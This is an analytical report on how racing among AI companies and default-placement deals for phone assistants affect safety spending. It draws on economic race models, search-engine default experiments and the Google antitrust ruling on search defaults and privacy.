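The same critical number of firms determines whether giving each firm more resources makes the race safer. More resources always speed up the race. With few firms, they can also reduce the risk of catastrophe, because firms spend some of the extra on safety, but with many firms they increase that risk. Placement payments take resources away from AI companies, so by this reasoning they would reduce safety in a market with few competitors and might increase it in a crowded one, but only if the companies can't easily raise more capital.

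### When rivals can slow down together

Companies that watch each other may be able to agree on a safer pace without a formal contract. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than full speed. There is no risk of disaster while both firms' capabilities stay within what safety knowledge can handle. Once either firm exceeds that limit, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

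Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability improves and shrinks at a rate δ as its rival's does, where α is larger than δ. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", a single number that summarises how dangerous it is to race forever from the safe limit:

- Below (1 − g)(α − δ), the firms race, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
- Between (1 − g)(α − δ) and (1 − g)α, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are possible outcomes.
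- Above (1 − g)α, keeping to a safe pace is still a possible outcome, but constant racing is not.

The lower limit comes from comparing both firms racing with both slowing down. If both slow down, each loses some growth but also faces a weaker rival, so its net loss depends on α − δ. The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. That firm loses the full α if it slows down alone, so it will slow down only if the danger is great enough.

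Suppose α is 2, δ is 1 and g is one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. If a phone maker then starts giving its default to the more capable assistant, it moves profit from one company to the other without creating any. In this model, that would raise α and δ by about the same amount. If each rose by 0.5, the lower limit would stay at 0.5 and the upper one would rise to 1.25. At an effective hazard of 1.1, the firms could then stay in a constant race, which was not possible before. They could still keep to a safe pace if each expected the other to do so.

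Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain. Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not notice for some time that a firm has sped up. If safety knowledge advances at half of full speed, a firm that races secretly for a year gains a lead of half a year's full-speed progress. At moderate levels of risk, a safe pace lasts only if rivals find out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track a company's internal models could shorten the delay.

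In *Racing to Ruin*, the same economists assume that stopping is permanent and that each firm may doubt its rival is rational. If firms trust each other very little, they never stop and disaster is certain. Detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can do harm at first, because a firm that expects to find out soon may wait for confirmation before stopping itself.

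### How much of the race comes from the prize

Companies might race because they want to get ahead, or because each bears only part of the risk it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these causes. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to use to make their AI more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

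A lab weighs each month of delay against the reduction in risk that it brings. If one common rule applied to all three labs, they would together accept another month of delay whenever it reduced the cumulative hazard, Gan's measure of total risk, by at least *r*, the monthly discount rate. A lab racing on its own requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. The first term is N times larger than *r* because each lab counts only its own share of the risk. The second is the value of taking the prize from rivals. With Gan's numbers, a common rule requires a reduction of 0.25% a month and a racing lab requires 8.3%.

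| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Early arrival matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Early arrival matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Early arrival doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

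If the prize didn't depend on arriving early, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But the two causes reinforce each other, so this share depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, the prize's dependence on early arrival accounts for 65% of the improvement.

These numbers illustrate a scenario and don't measure real companies. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and that choice partly explains the prize's large role. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the prize explains 44% of the difference on average, and the labs' failure to count the whole risk explains more.

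A default position could affect κ. Gan notes that early arrival matters less when customers can easily switch to a later model. A default that keeps users for years would make early arrival more valuable, while a one-year limit on placement contracts would make it less valuable. But the effect might be small, because the prize in Gan's model is commercial leadership in AI that outperforms every human scientist, and default placement on a phone is only a small part of that.

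More safety research doesn't remove labs' incentive to race. In Gan's model, raising every lab's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the labs didn't respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. A phone maker that required more safety research but still rewarded the earliest release might lose some of the benefit in the same way.

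Restraint by one lab also achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its two rivals reduce their capability research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the improvement a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about such commitments because they expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly does so. In Gan's model, whether rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing or speeding up depends on how large the prize is compared with what labs earn without it.

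### When new companies face lower safety expectations

The public may expect more safety from an established company than from a new one. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how this affects entry into the AI market. An established company risks its reputation if its model isn't safe enough. A newcomer can more easily avoid such damage, so it can concentrate on performance and may need much less data than the established company to compete.

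In one model, a company trains a single system to meet two partly conflicting goals, performance and safety. L measures how far apart the goals are, and τ is the largest safety error the public will tolerate. With unlimited data, an established company's performance error is (√L − √τ)², as long as τ is no larger than L.

Suppose L is 1. If the public tolerates a safety error of 0.04 from the established company, that company's performance error can't fall below 0.64. If the public would tolerate 0.25 from a newcomer, the newcomer's performance error could fall to 0.25. More data can't close this gap, because the gap comes from the stricter safety expectation placed on the established company.

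The public might expect more of an assistant once it became a phone's default, since millions of people would see its mistakes and the phone maker would share the blame. Its developer would then have a reason to invest more in safety. But a less careful rival might perform better and win the next contract if the phone maker chose on performance alone. Applying the same safety standard to every bidder would remove this advantage, although new companies would find it harder to enter.

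The model treats safety and performance as conflicting goals. In Tsoy's model, by contrast, extra safety data never make the product less useful, because companies have already chosen the balance between safety and performance that costs them least. Each view can be right for some kinds of safety work, since preventing messaging errors makes an assistant more useful but refusing more requests can make it less useful.

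### What determines the effect of competition

Competition can also make companies too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that must decide whether to release a product now or test it first. A company that releases early wins a larger share of the market. If the product turns out to be unsafe, the company can withdraw it but pays for only part of the harm already done.

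When testing is reliable, two competing companies would earn more in total by waiting to release their products, but each may release early for fear of losing customers to the other. When testing is unreliable and the products are very similar, each company may instead wait for the other to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe, even if they would earn more in total by both releasing immediately.

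The different results in these models depend largely on who bears the harm, who can observe safety, and whether the reward depends on timing.

In Tsoy's model, the buyer pays for its own product's accidents and can reduce them by spending more. In the race models, a disaster at one company hurts every company, so each has less reason to prevent it than the group as a whole does. Liability can correct part of this. For a single company with no rivals, Choi and colleagues find that the company's and the public's interests in release timing align when the ratio of harm the company doesn't pay for to harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to the company's profit. For example, if consumers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay for a third of the harm. Two competing companies may still release too early under the same rule.

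In Tsoy's model, buyers know how much each extra data point will reduce their accident costs, so they will pay for a safer AI system. A phone maker can test an assistant for messaging errors more easily than for resistance to misuse. An AI company that spent more on preventing cyberattacks might therefore be unable to prove that it had done so, and the phone maker would have no reason to pay for the extra protection. Rivals also need to see each other's progress to slow down together, and they couldn't learn about models still in development from a phone maker's tests of finished products.

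Timing matters little in Tsoy's model, where buyers benefit from fewer accidents and nobody wins by finishing first, but it matters a great deal in a race. Choi and colleagues list several reasons an early release can bring a lasting advantage, including user data and the difficulty of leaving an assistant that has learned one's habits. A default position strengthens both, since it brings in many users at once and keeps some who would otherwise leave.

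How often a phone maker chooses its default assistant could affect how much an AI company loses by delaying a release for testing. Suppose the phone maker chooses once a year, just before its new phone goes on sale. A company that spends two more months on testing might miss the deadline and lose a year of placement. If the phone maker could change the default at any time through a software update, the company would lose about two months of placement. It would then have more reason to finish its tests, even if the phone maker never looked at the results.

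## Field experiments on how defaults hold users

Experiments with search engines have measured how many people stay with a default, what keeps them there, and whether they leave when the product gets worse. If few leave, the company that holds the default has less reason to spend money on safety, even on safety features its users can see.

### Why people keep a default

In countries that count people as organ donors unless they object, well over 90% are donors, far more than in countries where people have to sign up. In one study, employees were 50% more likely to join a retirement savings plan when their employer enrolled them automatically. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites both examples and combines 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, making an option the default moved decisions toward it by 0.68 standard deviations.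 In yes-or-no choices, it raised the share of people who took the option by 27 percentage points.

That average may be too high if researchers and journals tend to publish only striking results. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with larger effects were missing. But Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed a broader collection of studies on nudges, which are small changes in how people are offered a choice. After they corrected for unpublished results, the average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that best fits defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12. The plausible range for that corrected figure was zero to 0.43, so the evidence was inconclusive. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) argued in a separate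 reply to the same collection that there is no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges.

Effects also vary widely between defaults. Of the 58 results that Jachimowicz and colleagues combined, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed that people chose an option less often when it was the default. An average over pensions, organ donation and shopping is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a default search engine or assistant.

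People may keep a default because changing it takes effort, because they never think about it, or because they read it as a recommendation. Jachimowicz and colleagues add that people may treat the default as something they already own and dislike giving it up. The researchers found that defaults had larger effects in studies where they looked like recommendations. They did not find larger effects where opting out took more effort, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out.

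If users treat a default as a recommendation, they may assume that somebody has vetted a preset assistant. The owner of a Galaxy phone who finds Gemini behind the side button might suppose that Samsung tested it, and so check its answers less carefully or give it access to more data. The AI company would then benefit from a reputation for safety whether or not it had done the work to earn it. But a bad assistant could also hurt Samsung. Research that Jachimowicz and colleagues cite found that defaults were weaker when people distrusted whoever had set them. If a phone maker installed a bad assistant, its customers might ignore its next default, which would then be worth less to bidders.

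### An experiment with Google and Bing

The most detailed evidence on search comes from Allcott and colleagues, who released a working paper in 2025 and slightly revised its figures in January 2026. In March and April 2024, they recruited American desktop users from Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 2,354 installed a browser extension that recorded their searches from two weeks before the first survey until two months after it. The results cover the 1,461 people who used one search engine consistently, searched often enough to study, and kept the extension to the end. All but 65 were Google users.

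The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to four groups. The table's last column covers everyone in a group, including people who turned down the money.

| Group | What happened | Bing's share of searches by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Saw instructions for changing bookmarks | About 1% |
| Active choice | Had to choose a default search engine and set it | 2.5% |
| Default change | Got an offer of $10 to use Bing for two days, then heard no more about it | 40% |
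| Switch bonus | Got an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then had to choose a default | 22% |

When people had to choose a search engine, only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing, while 14% of Bing users switched to Google. Most of those with Google as their default wanted it, or thought they did.

In the default change group, 81% accepted the $10. After the two days, they were free to go back to Google, and nobody reminded them to. Among those who had switched, Bing still had 66% of searches after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked some of the people who had stayed with Bing why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep using Bing.

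The switch bonus group had longer to try Bing and then had to choose actively whether to keep it. A third of those who had taken the money and switched did so. In the exit survey, 66% of those who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. The active choice group had faced the same decision without trying Bing first, so the difference between the groups comes from experience with the product.

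Bing users who tried Google for two weeks hardly changed their minds, apparently because they already knew Google well. Afterwards, Google had 16% of their searches, compared with 18% among Bing users who only had to choose a search engine.

### How many users never reconsider

Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users are persistently inattentive, meaning they never reconsider their search engine even if they would prefer another. The 95% confidence interval runs from 20% to 41%.

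The estimate depends on two comparisons. The first is between the active choice and control groups, which ended up only a percentage point or two apart, so the effort of changing the setting can't be what keeps most people on Google. The researchers put that switching cost at less than half a cent per two weeks. The second is between the default change and switch bonus groups, which had both tried Bing, though only the switch bonus group had to choose again. By the end, Bing had 40% of searches in the default change group and 22% in the switch bonus group. Part of that gap arises because more people accepted the default change group's two-day offer. Among people who switched, the figures were 46% and 35%. The remaining difference suggests that some users would have gone back to Google if they had been asked to choose again.

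The other 66% of users do reconsider, with an 82% chance of doing so in any two-week period. That explains why Bing's share fell quickly at first and then levelled off. But the experiment lasted only two months, so the claim that the remaining users never reconsider is an extrapolation. Some of the people who stayed with Bing may have switched back when they next bought a computer.

Allcott and colleagues find that too many users with a strong preference for Google stayed with Bing for inattention to be limited to choices that mattered little to them. If it were limited in that way, it could be harmless, and these users should have noticed and gone back to Google.

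In Chen and Schwartz's auction model, users stay until the other product's advantage exceeds their switching cost, but inattentive users stay however large the advantage becomes. Suppose a default assistant earns $10 a year from each user, and a fault in it would drive away 10% of attentive users. If everyone paid attention, the fault would cost the company $1 per user, and the company would spend up to that much to prevent it. If 34% of users never reconsider, the fault would cost only 66 cents per user, and the company's incentive to prevent it falls by about a third.

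The attentive users still protect the others to some extent, because everyone gets the same product. A serious failure might also make inattentive users pay attention, whereas nobody in the experiment had a reason to be alarmed about their search engine.

### What different rules would do

Allcott and colleagues used their estimates to simulate several changes to the US desktop market, treating Google and Bing as the only search engines. They assumed that neither company changes its product or advertising in response.

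| Change | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Chrome users must choose when they install the browser | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Google gives Bing its search data | 88.9% | +$0.01 |
| Bing becomes the default on every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users must choose | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| All users pay attention and know both products | 75.8% | +$5.92 |

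Inattention explains most of the effect of a Bing default. On Chrome, about 18% of users would choose Bing if they knew both products and paid attention. If Bing were the default, it would keep the 34% of users who never reconsider and 18% of the remaining 66%, or about 46% in total. Many of the inattentive users would prefer Google, some strongly, and their losses account for the $73.

The two-week trial avoids most of that loss because everyone eventually has to choose. It shifts far more users to Bing than an immediate choice does because people try Bing first. Allcott and colleagues conclude that Google's default on Chrome works mainly by keeping people from learning what Bing is like.

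A trial of this kind would help a safer assistant much less. In two weeks, users can learn whether an assistant is quick and gives useful answers, but not how often it sends private data to the wrong person if that happens once in several years. Ordinary use, however long, would not show how well it resists misuse by criminals. If AI companies knew that users would choose after a trial, they would have a reason to improve whatever users notice in the first two weeks.

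Users may also judge a product's hidden qualities by the ones they can see. The surveys asked people to compare Google and Bing on a five-point scale, and using Bing for two weeks raised Google users' rating of Bing's privacy by almost half a point. Ordinary searching reveals almost nothing about how Microsoft handles personal data. People seem to have liked Bing more than they expected and assumed that its privacy was better too. An AI company could similarly gain a reputation for safety by making its assistant more pleasant to use.

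### Making Bing worse

The treatment closest to a cut in safety spending made Bing's results worse without participants' knowledge. For half of the Google users in the $10 switch bonus group, the extension reversed the order of the ordinary results in a split second as each Bing page loaded, so the best match usually came last.

People who saw Bing's results in an altered order noticed the lower quality, even if they didn't know the cause. Their click rate on the top result fell from 24% to about 9%. They also rated Bing's overall quality and the relevance of its links about 0.4 points lower each than people who saw the normal order did.

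Far fewer people acted on it. Reversing the results lowered Bing's market share by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to a loss of 9 points. Bing kept somewhat more than a third of searches among people who had accepted payment to switch, so a loss of 3.4 points is roughly a tenth of their Bing searches, and 9 points would be a quarter. A company would hardly notice losing a tenth if it came with large savings, but losing a quarter would be serious, and the estimate is too imprecise to show which is closer to the true effect.

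By contrast, a $1 offer raised Bing's share to 31% for the two weeks it lasted. People who take surveys for money may be unusually responsive to a dollar, and the offer came with instructions for switching. Even so, many users were close to indifferent between the two search engines, yet there was no clear movement away from Bing when its results got worse.

A second treatment removed most advertisements from Bing's pages, and this didn't gain Bing more users either. The estimate is again imprecise, and a fault in the extension may have affected some participants. But the result doesn't support the assumption, central to Chen and Schwartz's model, that companies gain users by showing them fewer advertisements.

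The findings suggest that users are a weak check on a company that lets quality slip. Google's internal tests similarly suggested that significantly worse search results would cost it little revenue, according to the court opinion that Allcott and colleagues cite. Poorly ordered results affect nearly every search, and the participants rated them down. If users seldom leave over such a frequent fault, they are even less likely to leave over a weaker safety filter, which might affect one conversation in ten thousand.

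There are several reasons to be cautious about this inference. One is that Google users had low expectations of Bing to begin with. Allcott and colleagues wrote in ProMarket, an online publication on competition policy, that worsening Bing by reversing its results brought it only a little below those expectations. Users who expect an assistant to be safe might react more strongly when it isn't.

Bing was also the new product in this test. The participants had all used Google before and had agreed to try Bing in exchange for $10, which left out the people who disliked Bing most. The researchers didn't make Google worse, so the test doesn't show what happens when a product that people have used for years declines, which is the more important question for a default holder.

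The kind of harm also differs. Badly ordered search results waste a few seconds each time, while an assistant that sends someone's bank details to a stranger does rare but serious damage. The victim might leave at once, and other users might leave after reading about it in the news. Nobody in the experiment could hear about anyone else's search results. The findings therefore apply best to safety failures that are small, frequent and private, such as slightly unreliable health advice, and are of little use for predicting how users would respond to a scandal.

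Finally, the experiment measured only what users do. A phone maker that tested Bing would have found the reversed results within minutes.

### A trivia game with assigned search engines

In *The Anticompetitive Stickiness of Default Applications*, the legal scholar Omar Vásquez Duque tested defaults with a simpler experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants searched online for answers to trivia questions and could earn a bonus for correct ones. Half chose a search engine, while the other half started with a randomly assigned one and could switch.

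Being the default raised the probability that people would use a search engine by close to 50% for every engine except Google, according to a ProMarket article. The default made no difference for Google because most people chose it anyway. For weather apps, which people care less about, the effect was around 30%.

People who started with Bing or Yahoo tended to try that search engine before moving to Google. Bing's reputation improved substantially with use and Yahoo's did not, even though both ran on the same search algorithm. Users were evidently judging something other than the algorithm, perhaps the brand or the page layout. That could matter for assistants whose model supplier is hidden from the user. If Google made the model behind Siri safer, users might credit Apple or not notice.

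Each participant answered at most five questions per app, so the game can't show how long a default's effect lasts. Vásquez Duque expects weaker effects in real life, where people have more reason to switch to the product they prefer. The two-month results from Allcott and colleagues suggest otherwise, since many people who preferred Google were still using Bing long after the payment ended.

Evidence from an actual contract is more favourable to his view. In 2014 Yahoo became Firefox's default search engine in the United States. Vásquez Duque used data from other countries to estimate what Yahoo's American market share would have been without the deal, then compared that estimate with its actual share. The default added about two percentage points to a share of around 10%, but less than a year later the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. It may have faded because Firefox users,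 most of whom had installed the browser themselves, pay more attention to their settings than other people do, or because Yahoo disappointed them. If a default lasts only when users think well of the product, an AI company that wins one has a reason to maintain the quality that users notice.

In *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (2025), Vásquez Duque also studied the choice screens that European rules require. He found that they typically moved market shares by less than 2%, about what we would expect from the active choice group's results.

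### From desktop search to phone assistants

The participants in the Google and Bing experiment were younger and more educated than US adults as a whole. Their average age was 36, compared with 48, and 58% had a college degree, compared with 33%. People who sign up for paid research and install browser extensions may also be better with computers than most, in which case the general public would be slower to change a default. Adjusting the sample for age, income and education didn't change the main conclusions, but it couldn't correct for unmeasured differences.

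The participants also followed instructions to change their settings by hand, so they knew what their new default was. Phone buyers may never learn that the maker had a choice of assistants, so inattention could be more common among them.

Parts of the experiment were impossible to run on phones, where switching could be harder. One test on phones found that making people choose had a much larger effect. DuckDuckGo's *Google Search Mobile Market Share Likely to Drop Around 20%* reports that about 3,000 people in each of three countries used a menu of search engines on their phones. From their choices, the company predicted that such a menu would cut Google's mobile share by 20% in the United States, 22% in Britain and 16% in Australia. But DuckDuckGo runs a rival search engine and designed the menu itself, and picking a search engine from a menu is easier than using it for two months.

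*Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) sets out the design of the first academic study of search defaults on mobile devices, but reports no results. The study may provide better evidence on phones. It uses an iPhone feature to change participants' default search engine automatically. Some participants get DuckDuckGo, and others choose from a list that puts Google last or leaves it out. The researchers will check later whether the changes last and whether participants' opinions of the search engines have shifted.

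All of these experiments concern search engines. The closest that Allcott and colleagues came to assistants was a survey question about the AI chat features of Google and Bing. After using Bing for two weeks, Google users raised their rating of its AI chat relative to Google's by 0.6 points, more than twice as much as they raised their rating of its links. They probably had little experience with either company's AI chat in early 2024, so a default that introduced them to one could change their opinion considerably.

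By late 2026, many people already know ChatGPT or another assistant from its app. They may resemble the Bing users, who already knew Google well and learned little from trying it. A default would then do less to keep them from discovering a rival, though it could still retain users who never think about their settings.

People also combine assistants more readily than search engines. In the experiment, only 6.6% of users made more than a tenth of their searches on an engine that wasn't their default, while Samsung's research found that most people used several AI agents. Someone who uses two assistants every week can compare them and move sensitive questions to the one they trust more without changing settings. That would strengthen the incentive to prevent visible failures.

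Stored memory makes an assistant harder to leave than a search engine, because the assistant has learned its user's habits. Users might then stay after a failure that would have made them leave in the first week, so an AI company would have more reason to be careful with new users than with established ones. That difference would shrink if people could take their stored memory to a rival.

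## Court findings on search defaults, quality and privacy

Google once measured how much revenue it would lose if its search results got worse. The result became public in the US antitrust case over its search engine, along with what it paid for default placement and how it weighed its users' privacy. Few public records show in such detail how a company with a valuable default trades off protecting its users against making money.

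The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and another 38 states brought a related case that December. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), written by Judge Mehta after a nine-week trial in 2023, held that Google had broken Section 2 of the Sherman Act by using default contracts to protect its monopoly. Section 2 forbids companies to gain or keep a monopoly by unfair means.

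### What the trial could establish

The trial gave Judge Mehta unusually good access to what Google's managers knew. The parties exchanged millions of pages before it began, and he admitted more than 3,500 exhibits and heard dozens of witnesses, including senior executives under cross-examination. Forecasts that managers wrote for one another are better evidence of what they believed than press releases. However, some of their discussions are missing because Google failed to preserve its employees' chat messages, a failure Mehta declined to punish.

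Mehta had to decide whether the contracts helped Google keep a monopoly, not how defaults affect safety spending. The law didn't require the plaintiffs to show what the market would have been like without the contracts, so he never had to estimate what Google would have spent on quality or privacy in that market. Lawyers on each side chose documents that helped their case, and nobody could compare Google with a similar company that had no defaults.

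The findings are therefore strong evidence of what Google knew and chose, but much weaker evidence that the default caused those choices. Google's size, its advertising business and its managers' opinions could have led to the same ones.

The ruling also has little to do with assistants. The Justice Department had included a claim about Google's voice assistant, but Mehta decided it in Google's favour before the trial.

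### What Google paid

In 2021 Google paid distributors more than $26 billion for default placement, usually as a share of the advertising revenue from searches made through it. In return, the distributors also agreed not to preload any other general search engine. About half of all US searches went through access points that these contracts covered. Another fifth came from copies of Chrome that users had installed themselves, where Google is also the default.

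Google spent $8.4 billion running its search engine in 2020, about a third of what it paid distributors in 2021. This comparison is rough because the years differ. In his introduction, Mehta gives a higher ratio, with the 2021 payments nearly four times all of Google's other search costs combined.

Google still had money to spend on quality and privacy after paying for default placement. The payments took about 18% of its 2021 advertising revenue, which was more than $146 billion. According to Finding 8, its gross margin on search and related services was 76% to 82% a year between 2014 and 2021. Google could have doubled its search budget and still made a large profit. If it held back from some improvement, that was probably because it expected too little in return. An AI company that spends more than it earns may have less money for such improvements.

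Revenue sharing can weaken an AI company's incentive to improve its product even when the company has plenty of money. Suppose it gives a phone maker 40% of the revenue from the phone maker's users, and a safety measure costing $8 million would keep users who bring in $10 million. The AI company would receive only $6 million and lose $2 million, although the two companies together would gain $2 million. The phone maker could offer to pay part of the cost, but it would need to know about the measure and trust the AI company's estimate of its effect. A fixed payment per device avoids this problem because the AI company keeps all the extra revenue.

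The largest contract was with Apple, which received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. Google forecast that if it lost the default on Apple's devices, it would lose 60% to 80% of its iPhone searches and between $28.2 billion and $32.7 billion in net revenue. This fall is steeper than the one Allcott and colleagues simulated for desktop computers. Nobody has tested the forecast, but it helps explain why Google was willing to pay so much.

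### The test of worse results

Google uses the judgements of human raters to give its search results an "information satisfaction" score. According to finding 134, the company estimated in a 2020 study that cutting quality by one point on this scale, a marked reduction, would lower its search revenue by between 0.66% and 0.99%.

The gap between Google and Bing gives an idea of how large one point is. An expert for Google put the gap at 3.9 points in March 2022, though another witness testified that there was reason to think this was too high, according to a trial transcript from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2023). If the expert was right, the cut in the test would have taken Google about a quarter of the way down to Bing's level, or a larger share of the way if the real gap was smaller.

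Mehta treated the result as a sign of monopoly power. A company in a competitive market can't let its product get noticeably worse or raise its prices without worrying that customers will leave.

But a cut in quality that loses little revenue is profitable only if it saves more than it loses. At Google's 2021 revenue, the estimated loss is $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, which equals 11% to 17% of what Google spent on running search in 2020. The test measured how users would respond to lower quality, and is not evidence that Google later made its results worse.

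One of Google's witnesses also cautioned that larger quality cuts might lose far more revenue than the one-point result suggests. Users may tolerate a small decline but leave in large numbers after a bigger one. Multiplying the result by 3.9 would imply that Google could fall to Bing's quality and lose only 3% to 4% of its revenue, which is a much stronger claim than the test supports. A company that cut quality a little every year might pass the point where users leave before its tests revealed the risk.

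Ryan Moulton, a Google engineer who has worked on search rankings for more than 18 years, has objected more broadly to how courts read such evidence. He wrote that "when search results are worse, people attempt fewer tasks", Search Engine Roundtable reported. If he is right, poor quality can hurt a company even when nobody switches to a rival, because people search less.

Something similar could happen with assistants. A person who gets a wrong answer about a tax form may keep the assistant but stop asking it about tax. An AI company funded by advertisements would lose some revenue, while one that charged a flat subscription might lose none and even save on computing. People who misuse an assistant would have no such reason to cut back, since a weaker filter makes it more useful to them.

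Even allowing for these doubts, the test suggests that losing Apple's default would have cost Google at least about 20 times as much as a one-point fall in quality. A company facing those figures would watch its largest distributor more closely than small changes in quality, unless the distributor was watching quality too.

### Evidence that quality still mattered

Google kept working on the quality of its search engine. Mehta called it the best in the industry and credited the company's success partly to its engineers and steady innovation. Google told the court that it set yearly goals for raising its information satisfaction score, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*. When it found that Bing was returning results faster, it pushed to speed up its own.

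That last episode is good evidence that even a rival with about 6% of searches can put pressure on a default holder. But users experience speed every time they search, and Google could easily time Bing's pages from outside. An AI company can't as easily learn how many dangerous requests a rival's assistant refuses, and few of its users would notice if the rival did better.

Search on Windows computers is another reason to doubt that defaults decide everything. Windows comes with Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses Bing by default, yet most Windows searches go to Google, largely because people install Chrome. Findings 23 to 25 give each company's share of US searches in 2020.

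| Search engine | All devices | Mobile devices |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 89.2% | 94.9% |
| Bing | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Yahoo | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| DuckDuckGo | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Others | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Google received 84% of desktop searches, even though its main rival controlled the operating system. Bing still did much better on desktops than on phones, which Mehta attributed to its default position on Edge, where it received about 80% of searches. Some of those users may prefer Microsoft's products, but that is unlikely to fully explain why Bing's share on Edge was so far above its usual share.

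Mehta also accepted that a default holds fewer people when the product is poor. This fits the Firefox case, in which Yahoo became the default but its gain soon faded. Google's default was powerful partly because most people were content with Google. A company that let its product decline far enough would lose some of the value of the default it had paid for.

Distributors also cared about quality. Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that no price Microsoft could offer would persuade Apple to preload Bing. His testimony supports the view that a distributor protects its customers by refusing an inferior product, however much the bidder would pay.

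If Apple wouldn't consider Bing at any price, as the same testimony suggests, Google was unlikely to lose the contract over a one-point decline that left it well ahead. Mehta accordingly rejected Google's argument that it had won its defaults through competition for the contracts. A distributor's standards put more pressure on a company when a rival is close behind. Suppose two assistants were about equally good, a contract was worth $30 billion, and a visible decline in safety raised the chance of losing it by four percentage points. The expected loss would be $1.2 billion, about as much as Google stood to lose from its users' reaction to worse results.

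Microsoft invested nearly $100 billion in search over two decades, according to finding 10, but Bing's share never rose above 12%. Judge Mehta concluded that Google's contracts had reduced the incentive to invest and innovate in search. If default contracts had the same effect on assistants, companies without a default might have little reason to outspend the default holder on safety.

Google used its power most clearly against advertisers. Mehta found that it charged them more for text advertisements on its results pages than a competitive market would have allowed, and that the contracts let it reduce the quality of those advertisements. A default holder may therefore exploit its position through advertising before it makes its service worse in ways users notice.

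### Privacy as a parallel to safety

Privacy is the closest thing in Judge Mehta's opinion to AI safety. A company has to give something up to protect privacy, users can't easily see how well the company does so, and the harm from failing may appear years later or never. Mehta's findings on privacy are numbered from about 114 to 125.

Google's rivals offered stronger privacy protection. DuckDuckGo, founded in 2008, tries to distinguish itself through privacy and doesn't keep a history of each person's searches. Neeva, a newer search engine, carried no advertisements and so had less reason to profile its users. Neither took much market share from Google.

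Google weighed the business case for offering more privacy. Data about what people search for and click on help the company improve its results, and more users and better results attract advertisers. Google collects as much of this data in 13 months as Bing does in more than 17 years. Stronger privacy would therefore have reduced Google's advantage over rivals, and the company had little to gain from it unless users were likely to leave without it.

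Google's policy on storing data is the clearest example. Unless users change the setting, the company keeps 18 months of their search history and activity. It chose that period although 74% of users in a survey wanted it to keep their data for less than a year.

The survey doesn't prove that most users would have been better off with a shorter retention period. People who are asked how long a company should keep their data have no reason to say "longer", and they may not consider that the data improve their search results. Anyone who objects can also change the setting. In its court filing, Google called its approach "a reasoned business judgment consistent with a competitive marketplace" and denied degrading its product.

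But the 18-month period is itself a default setting. Many people never look at such settings, as Allcott and colleagues found with search engines, so in practice Google chose for them. A business judgement also depends on how many customers a company expects to lose. If few people will leave over privacy because Google is the default on most phones, a reasonable manager may recommend keeping the data longer. Google's description of its choice and the plaintiffs' criticism of it can therefore both be correct.

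It is less clear that Google would have chosen differently without its defaults. DuckDuckGo's small share could mean that defaults kept people from trying it, or that most people care more about good results than about privacy. In the second case, a company competing for every user might also have kept the data for 18 months. The opinion doesn't cover any period or country in which Google lacked its defaults and set its privacy policy under competitive pressure, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

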